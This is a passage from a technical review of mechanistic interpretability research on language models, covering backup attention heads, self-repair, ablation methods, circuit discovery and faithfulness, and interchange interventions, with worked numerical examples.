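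Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight by the effect of removing it. Effectiveness estimates how much the output distribution changes, and helpfulness is the average increase in prediction error. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the error by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-log unit for a language model's error), which suggests that most virtual weights can be ignored. But the remaining 30% of the 331 million weights still far outnumber the original model's 2.9 million parameters, and in a random sample almost half the weights had positive average helpfulness. Determining even the sign of a weight's helpfulness took a very large amount of text, because a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

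## Attention heads that matter only when others are removed

Attribution scores describe the components of an intact model. A component can score close to zero because another would do the same work if the first were removed. The best-known example involves GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and prompts like the one about John and Mary at the store.

### Name movers and their backups

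Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, and the mean difference across all the prompts was 3.56.

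They traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads, which work in three steps:

1. Heads at the second "John" detect that this name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry that information to the end of the prompt, where it turns later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads at the end of the prompt attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

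The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head, both counted from zero. The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote the right name to the output. The eight with the largest direct influence after the removal are called backup name movers. In the intact model, four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly copy "John".

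### Why single removals miss redundancy

Suppose two heads contribute a and b to an output measure m = min(1, a + b), and a = b = 1 on some prompt.

| Heads removed | m |
|---|---|
| None | min(1, 2) = 1 |
| The head contributing a | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| The head contributing b | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| Both | min(1, 0) = 0 |

Each head has a per-input effect of 0, although the heads together account for the whole output. The gradients are also 0, because the output is saturated.

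On a prompt where b is 0, removing the head that contributes a lowers m from 1 to 0. If one prompt in five is like this, the head's mean effect is 0.2, although its effect is 1 on those prompts and 0 on the others. The head itself can be the same on both kinds of prompt.

Both heads in this example are always active, but a backup can also have no influence until another head is removed, as in m = a + (1 − a) × b. With a = b = 1, removing either head again leaves m unchanged, and removing both brings it to 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a similar construction to prove that, in the intact model, a dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed as an irrelevant head.

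### Direct and total effects

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work without those parts. *The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which makes dropout an unlikely explanation.

The experiment compared two measures of a layer's importance on prompts about facts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is unexpected because an ablation can also remove information that later layers use. Ablating one attention layer, for instance, made a later attention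 layer add more to the top answer's logit. It also made some late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower that logit, lower it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount for a given head varied greatly between tokens. The rest of the model made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and for more than all of it on others, where removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the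 effect of ablation on that token.

Part of the repair turned out to be a side effect of normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S is this number before the ablation and S′ the number after it, and no other component responds, then

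change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% difference in scale offsets 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalization offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Individual neurons in later layers also contributed to the repair. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The neurons responsible varied across prompts. Among the tokens with the most repair for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of them.

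### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

*Conditional Co-Ablation* offers a way to search for backups once a researcher knows the primary heads, which here are the three name movers:

1. Remove each candidate head from the intact model and measure the size of the change in the output.
2. Remove all the primary heads together.
3. Remove each candidate as well and measure the size of the further change.
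4. Subtract the size in step 1 from the size in step 3, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. Computing the score therefore doesn't require knowing the right answer. A head that matters equally with and without the name movers gets a score of 0, however important it is.

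The test was to pick out the eight known backups from the 141 heads other than the name movers. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking heads by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removal from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
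| Growth in effect between the two conditions | 0.941 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 |

The rise from 0.60 to 0.94 is large, but only four of the eight top-ranked heads are known backups. The labels aren't fully independent of the method, since Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then influenced the output. The last row in the table also weakens the case for the method, because its ranking uses only how closely the size of each head's output rises and falls with that of the name movers, without removing anything. This result doesn't contradict the proof about dormant backups, which covers only measurements of one head at a time.

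Freezing these heads at their outputs from the intact model gives better evidence that they carry out the repair. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct effect from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Then freezing the backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads instead lowered it by 0.90.

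The ranking also depends on which heads the researcher removes first. With other sets of three heads, matched for the overall damage they cause, the AUC dropped to about 0.40. The score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests across several kinds of primary heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method only weakly predicts which heads will compensate outside the circuit that inspired it.

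### Repair or standing opposition

Anti-erasure suggests that a model can seem to repair itself without any component switching on. If a component always pushes against the name movers in proportion to their signal, it will push less when they are removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair is this proportional response. They changed the signal in steps because a single deletion can't distinguish a component that responds in proportion from one that switches on.

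Take two matched prompts with opposite answers. A component has the value a on the prompt under study and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them. Replacing the component's value with v then amounts to a dose of

λ = (v − m) / (a − m).

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 substitutes the partner's value.

Zero ablation can give almost any dose. Suppose a is 5 and a′ is 3, so m is 4. Setting the component to zero gives a dose of −4 on the first prompt, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong, and a dose of +4 on the partner prompt, which strengthens the original signal. If the two values were 5 and −5, the dose would be 0 on both prompts. Mean ablation of the name movers typically gives a dose near 0, but for head 9.6 the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

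For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the right answer's lead disappeared when that component took its value from the partner prompt. They fitted this contribution with a straight line,

contribution = own + γ × λ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight.

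The main experiments tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91% of the variance at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. The size of a slope correlated at 0.73 with a measure, computed from the weights alone, of how well the later component can read what the earlier one writes.

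They repeated the test on GPT-2 small by changing the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13, for a backup head. Head 11.10 had a curved response, which became nearly straight once they also controlled 10.7, because much of the signal reaches 11.10 through 10.7.

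The dose account is convincing for head 10.7, which lowers the right name's logit in the intact model and does so less as the name movers' signal fades. The account is weaker for the backups, because a negative slope shows only that a head contributes more when the signal weakens, which is also true of a backup that gradually takes over. As a group, the backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation* already had a positive direct effect on the right answer before any heads were removed. The slope's link to the weights doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, since a backup would also need a connection to the name movers.

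Ahmad and colleagues found that interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out doses with about a quarter of the squared error of a straight line. They conclude that the response is smooth but not necessarily straight. The smoothness counts against a sudden switch, but a gradual takeover would produce much the same response.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the two mechanisms separately. They zeroed heads that retrieve the right name and compared the actual drop in the logit difference with the direct effect they had removed. In GPT-2 XL, with ten heads removed, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression by heads like 10.7 accounted for 0.32 of this, changes in all other heads and multilayer perceptrons for 0.51, and normalization for the rest. Released opposition was therefore at least a third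 of the repair, and possibly more, because the 0.51 could include anti-erasure neurons. These results don't show that standing opposition explains all self-repair.

The amount of repair also differed between models. After a direct loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M made up about 0.55, more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B made up only about 0.12. Pythia-12B still had backup heads, though. In a related test, its later heads' responses added up to just 0.07 logits, but freezing the heads that responded most helpfully increased the damage by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel. If so, a total over heads can hide large effects, as an average over prompts can.

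### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Two interventions on the same component can disagree even if no other component responds. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model whose decision depends on the sign of a sum. Each component adds its value α, multiplied by a fixed weight β. Patching a component's value from a donor prompt into a receiver prompt changes the sum by

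β × (α on the donor − α on the receiver),

while ablating the component on the receiver changes it by

−β × (α on the receiver).

Suppose two components each have a weight of 1, a value of −0.5 on the receiver and a value of 1 on the donor. The receiver's sum is −1. Patching either component raises the sum to 0.5 and flips the decision, but ablating either one raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. An experimenter who used only one method would therefore judge each component decisive or dispensable depending on whether that method was patching or ablation.

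The opposite can happen when a component has the same large value on both prompts, since patching then changes nothing.

These formulas are exact only if the other components keep their values. Khemais points out that ablating a head in a real transformer also changes the input to the multilayer perceptron in the same layer. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the simple model generally predicted the results less well when this change was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations.

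### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A head's output on a prompt is its average output plus a deviation specific to that prompt. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later layers depend on the average, zeroing the head can do damage unrelated to the information in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation partly because zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over prompts with three different names, because an average over ordinary task prompts would still contain the information that one name appears twice.

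The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports the loss of accuracy from ablating the 1% of units most closely associated with each of several grammatical phenomena. Across phenomena, the losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero.

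Zero ablation and mean ablation can even point to different heads. One SAE feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing head 3 in that layer reduced the feature's activation by 57%, while zeroing head 6 reduced it by 12%. Mean-ablating head 3 raised the activation by 7%, and the largest change under mean ablation was a 14% rise for head 2. Using only zero ablation, a researcher would have concluded that head 3 drives the feature. Head 3's constant output may keep the feature active without carrying information about whether a word has been repeated. These percentages come from a single training run of one SAE, and nobody tried resample ablation.

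*Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that zeroing, averaging and swapping all rank the first multilayer perceptron as the most important component when GPT-2 small recalls facts. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the choice of method mattered more when heads were ranked by their effect in the intact model (AUC of 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation) than with the growth score (0.941 and 0.974).

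The gap between ablation methods can become much wider when an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the three kinds of ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when used to remove the components identified as necessary for a prediction. When only those components were kept, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and in 3% with resample ablation. The 33% figure is inflated because zeroing the rest of the model also removes the components that oppose the answer.

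## Whether one explanation covers a whole task

Wang and colleagues offered their 26 heads as an explanation of how GPT-2 small handles all prompts like the one about John and Mary. Most research on circuits likewise explains each task with one set of components and connections. If the model processes some of a task's prompts differently from others, no single circuit describes what happens on every prompt, and the usual way of finding circuits doesn't check for such differences.

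### From scores to a circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, and an edge runs from one node to any later node that can read its output. They then take four steps:

1. Collect prompts for the task and pair each with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer.
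2. Score every edge on every prompt, usually with a gradient-based estimate such as integrated gradients.
3. Average each edge's scores over the dataset.
4. Keep the top-ranked edges, as few as possible, that reach a target faithfulness on new prompts, generally at least 80%.

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)).

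Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual answer, and m(empty) is its value when every edge carries activations from the counterfactual prompt. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75. The score can exceed 1, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the empty one.

The third step treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation. Suppose edge A scores 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, edge B does the opposite, and edge C scores 0.1 on every prompt. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so a two-edge circuit contains A and B, although no prompt uses both. Rare features also get low averages. If only one prompt in 20 relied on B, its average would be 0.05, which is below C's, and the circuit would leave B out and fail on those prompts.

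### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what averaging does by mixing tasks. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half of the prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =", and the other half were entity-binding prompts, which list the contents of several boxes and ask what is in one of them. The researchers kept the top 5% of the model's edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
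|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly two circuits joined together. Rai and colleagues got similar results with other pairs of tasks, two other models and two other scoring methods. So a circuit's high faithfulness on a dataset doesn't show that the model handles every prompt in the dataset the same way.

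### Variants of one task

A dataset that everyone regards as one task is a more worrying case, since researchers wouldn't normally mix addition with boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. The John and Mary task, for example, had versions with two or three people, in the active or passive voice, and with letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variants of the same kind. They counted a failure only when the circuit lost more faithfulness than chance variation in the test prompts could explain.

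In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so these totals mostly describe that task. All nine pairs for sequence completion (continuing a repeated sequence) transferred in both directions, while 4 of the 21 pairs for the John and Mary task failed in both directions.

Some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Transfer weakened steadily as the distance between the positions grew.

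The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. When only one variant's circuit works on both variants, that variant may involve everything the other needs and more, or the two mechanisms may only partly overlap.

Comparing two circuits' edges doesn't show whether transfer between them is one-way or two-way. The median Jaccard index (the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either) was 0.45 across the seven pairs, 0.55 for pairs with one-way transfer and 0.54 for pairs with two-way transfer.

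### Grouping prompts before averaging

If averaging merges different mechanisms, one remedy is to separate the prompts first. Rai and colleagues group prompts by their attribution scores, without using any labels for the task or variant:

1. Score every edge on each prompt. This gives a list of roughly ten thousand numbers per prompt for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama-3.1-8B.
2. Find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total absolute score. Replace the list with a 1 for each edge in the set and a 0 for every other edge.
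3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group prompts whose numbers are close together.
5. Run an ordinary circuit-finding method on each group.

When the prompts came from a mixture of tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. For GPT-2 small, the method produced three clusters of sequence-completion prompts and four of John and Mary prompts. The sequence-completion circuits were highly faithful on their own task, but their faithfulness was close to zero on almost all the John and Mary prompts. The reverse held for the other four circuits. When the experimenters split the prompts at random instead, each group's circuit worked on both tasks.

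The method did less well within tasks. On the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, 87 to 100% of the prompts fell into clusters made up mainly of one variant. The circuits for these clusters specialized clearly in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. On the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random splitting. The experimenters also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because the automatic choice produced too many. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know that number.

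Rai and colleagues present the clusters as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism. They are right to be cautious, because the method assumes that prompts with similar attribution scores involve similar computations.

### Templates and prompt families

Small changes in wording can change the circuit. Wu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of variation. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same dataset, and scoring by conductance reduces it. Rephrasing variance is how much the circuit changes when they word the prompts differently. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt.

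To study rephrasing, researchers identified a circuit in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied by template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. In their example, they found a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence, but when they patched it in another sentence, the model favoured singular verbs.

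Models trained to have mostly zero weights have smaller task circuits, but Wu and colleagues found that they still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates did increase as the share of zero weights grew. However, the overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the sparser models may simply have had fewer components for everything.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) examines how such circuits differ. Its method traces a circuit from a single run on a single prompt. A head attends more strongly from one position to another when the vectors at the two positions match better along certain directions, which can be computed from the head's weights. The method splits the output of every earlier component along these directions and ranks the pieces by their estimated effect on the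 attention. It then removes pieces in that order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend there. Repeating this for the heads that sent the signals gives the whole circuit.

Franco and colleagues applied the method to John and Mary prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters by wording. Some researchers call such clusters prompt families.

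Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's clusters and plays the same role in each, but very different signals direct its attention. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and this match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the right answer is the first name, this mechanism can't work, and head 9.9 receives more general signals about repeated and parallel structure.

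A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the clusters. Only 63% of the descriptions in GPT-2 small fitted a signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

The same pattern appeared across languages. When a multilingual model completed such prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, its circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. It used many of the same components in all four languages, but the signals between those components often differed from one language to another.

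A list of heads alone would hide these differences, so how consistent a circuit looks depends on the units researchers use to describe it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this for six tasks and five models. The experimenters took the top-scoring 10% of units on each prompt and computed the share that belonged to the task's common core, meaning the units selected on at least half of the task's prompts. The median share was 88.6% when the units were heads and multilayer perceptrons, but 3.9% when they were single neurons.

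Circuits made of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons were stable across prompts but barely specific to their task. Removing a task's own core of these components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's core. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Heads and multilayer perceptrons recur from prompt to prompt largely because every task needs them. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were multilayer perceptrons. Circuits made of SAE features, tested in Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific to their task as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

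### Faithfulness on a single prompt

Faithfulness on a single sample can vary widely with circuit size. Wu and colleagues report a sentence on which faithfulness differed from its ideal value of 1 by 0.267 when the circuit had 31 edges but by around 80 when the circuit was larger. They found the circuits for that sentence alone, so averaging over other prompts can't be the cause.

They trace the extreme values to the denominator of the formula. Here m is the difference in probability between the right and wrong verbs, and the denominator is the change in the full model's m from the counterfactual sentence to the original. If the full model's change is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.60, faithfulness is 0.75. If the full model's change is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, faithfulness is 5, even though the two changes differ by only 0.04, compared with 0.20 in the first case.

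Adding an edge to a circuit can make its faithfulness score worse if the circuit leaves out another edge that cancels its effect. If one edge contributes 0.50 and another −0.49, the full change is 0.01. A circuit with only the first edge has a faithfulness of 50, which is further from the full model's score of 1 than an empty circuit's score of 0.

The data fit this explanation. The ratio tended to be worst on sentences where the full model's change was small, while the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to grow with that change. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the variance across samples largely benign.

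They also found that a stronger response comes mainly from larger contributions by the top-ranked edges. On sentences with a weak response, the scores are spread more evenly over many edges, so a circuit of fixed size accounts for a smaller share of the total. The extreme ratios may be harmless, but a small circuit still leaves out more of the computation on these sentences, which matters when explaining the model's answer to one of them.

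### Different edges, same function

Two circuits can also share few edges and still do the same thing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied two scoring methods to the same task and model, and the resulting circuits of heads and multilayer perceptrons overlapped by only 0.23 on average. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Overlap alone would suggest that changing the scoring method matters more than changing the task.

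*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words were. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, except in a control condition that sampled words from all four in proportion to their frequency. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits, and generated new prompts for each one.

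Repeating the extraction within the same band changed the edges almost as much as switching bands did. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. The circuits had seemed specialized because only about 15% of all the edges selected in that model appeared in every condition, and because the circuits for rare words were consistently larger than those for common words in the four larger models.

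To find out what the condition-specific edges do, Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition the added edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. In the other models, this percentage ranged from 81 to 96%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only the common ones, except in the smallest model, which was poor at the task to begin with.

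They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with words from one frequency band into a prompt with words from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. They think it arises because the model has several routes that can do the same work, as with backup heads. Their extraction method removes edges one at a time when doing so barely changes the output, so tiny differences between datasets can determine which route it keeps.

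Transfer was imperfect, though, and in the largest model it was weaker in one direction. Circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common ones, while circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Under a test like Rai and colleagues', this could count as one-way transfer. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the circuits for rare words being larger. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rare words were not systematically larger, and the gap reversed in four of the five models.

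A circuit can therefore fail on a variant because it leaves out edges the model needs for it, even if the mechanism is the same. This weakens the evidence from the 86 pairs with one-way transfer. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same share of edges, which rules out differences in circuit size, but the same limit leaves out more of what the model needs on a harder variant.

### When a structural difference counts

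To check whether these transfer tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known ways of finding the answer. If the prompt began with one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy the token after it. If it began with the other cue, the model had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the final token in a table it had memorized in training.

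Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating multilayer perceptrons did the opposite. The two rules thus relied on different components, which the experimenters knew before they looked for any circuits.

| Comparison | Two known routes | Word-frequency bands |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of repeated circuits from one condition | 0.79 | 0.39 to 0.80 |
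| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 0.21 | 0.37 to 0.76 |
| Benefit of condition-specific edges elsewhere, relative to their own condition | −6% | 81 to 97% |

With two real routes, the overlap between conditions was far below the overlap between repeated extractions, and edges specific to one route were useless for the other. Neither was true of the frequency bands. Low overlap alone can't distinguish the two situations, because the overlap between repeated extractions for the same task and frequency band fell to 0.39 in the largest Pythia model.

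A difference in edges is therefore convincing evidence of a different computation if it clearly exceeds the variation between repeated extractions and each circuit fails on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues' seven pairs meet the second condition. Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates seem to meet the first, since circuits overlapped well within a group, but the reversed verb is only one example of failed transfer. They would need to test transfer systematically between the groups to show that the model has two separate ways of making verbs agree.

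The transfer test has to keep only the selected edges. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which lets information travel along edges outside the circuit. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised the apparent accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 0.22 to 0.85, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly perfect.

Successful transfer doesn't prove that every detail is the same either. In GPT-2, head 9.9 performs the same function in both prompt families but responds to different signals in each. Makou and colleagues' circuits consist of whole components and apply to all token positions at once, so they can't rule out such differences between frequency bands.

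### Testing what an activation stands for

Interchange interventions test a more specific claim than a circuit makes. The researcher writes down a small causal model of the task and specifies where in the network each of its variables is stored. To test one variable, the researcher patches the activation at the variable's location from a source input into a run on a base input and checks the output. The causal model predicts the output if the variable takes its value from the source and everything else comes from the base. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the prediction is right.

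The location can be a whole activation or part of one. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space along which the swap changes the output as predicted.

An accuracy of 0.78 could mean that the hypothesis is slightly wrong on every kind of input, or that it is right on some kinds and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to distinguish these possibilities by mapping where the hypothesis holds:

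1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable.
3. Perform the swap on every pair of inputs in a sample. Draw a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two points if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions.
4. Look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Set it aside as a "bucket", and repeat on the rest if needed.
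5. Train a classifier to predict from an input's features which bucket it belongs to.

Finding the largest fully connected group in a graph is computationally hard, so the fourth step uses a shortcut. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected, and stops when any addition would bring the density below 98%. The largest group found this way becomes the bucket.

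The fifth step is needed because the algorithm builds the buckets from the swap results, which guarantees high accuracy inside each one. Any sample also contains some groups of inputs between which swaps happen to work. If a classifier can sort new inputs into buckets and swaps still work within those buckets, the boundary reflects a real difference between the inputs.

### A worked example: (o1 and o2) or o3

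Li and colleagues first tried the method on a logic task with a known structure. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on strings of six tokens until it judged 99.7% of them correctly. The right answer is

(o1 and o2) or o3,

where o1 and o2 each state that a certain pair of tokens differs and o3 states that a third pair matches. Each of the three is true half of the time.

They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis that contained only the final answer. The search found a direction in layer 7, at a position before the final one, where swapping appeared to transfer the answer with an accuracy of about 0.78. For most inputs in the main bucket, "o1 and o2" is false. The answer on these inputs is o3, so a direction that stores o3 appears to store the answer.

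If the direction stores exactly o3, we can deduce the result of every swap. The network would combine o3 from the source with "o1 and o2" from the base, whereas the hypothesis predicts the source's complete answer.

| "o1 and o2" in the base | "o1 and o2" in the source | Predicted output | Actual output | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Source's o3 | Source's o3 | 9/16 |
| True | True | True | True | 1/16 |
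| False | True | True | Source's o3 | 3/16 |
| True | False | Source's o3 | True | 3/16 |

The prediction is always correct in the first two rows and half the time in the last two. If the three conditions are independent, the overall accuracy is 10/16 + 3/16 = 13/16, or about 0.81, which is close to the measured 0.78. The graph splits for the same reason. Two inputs from different rows of the truth table for "o1 and o2" are connected only if o3 is true in both, which happens a quarter of the time.

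The table also shows that a high score inside a bucket isn't always evidence about what the direction stores. Among inputs where "o1 and o2" is true, every swap succeeds because the answer is true whatever the direction contains. Only the bucket where "o1 and o2" is false provides evidence, because there the output changes with the source.

Based on the boundary between the buckets, Li and colleagues added "o1 and o2" to the hypothesis as a separate variable. Swapping it worked almost perfectly at one location but only partly at an earlier one. Sorting the inputs again at the earlier location separated them by o1, which showed that the model computes o1 before combining it with o2. Starting from the answer alone, the researchers recovered the structure of the formula in two rounds. The results also indicated that the model doesn't use "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", a different computation that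 gives the same answers.

### Entity binding and factual recall

The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and prompts with ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the position of the relevant sentence. If so, copying the activation at the end of the question from one prompt into a second prompt should make the model name the person in the second prompt whose sentence has the same position as the relevant sentence in the first.

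Only 24% of the pairs in the graph were connected. The main bucket contained mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last one, while questions about the six in between fell outside it. Earlier researchers had plotted accuracy for each position and found that the positional mechanism weakens in the middle of the list. Li and colleagues found the same boundary from the graph.

On new prompts, a rule based only on the sentence's position selected a group with 90% swap accuracy and 81% of pairs connected. A classifier that used SAE features from the model did better, with 98% accuracy and 97% of pairs connected. The features presumably capture something besides position that determines whether the mechanism works on a given prompt.

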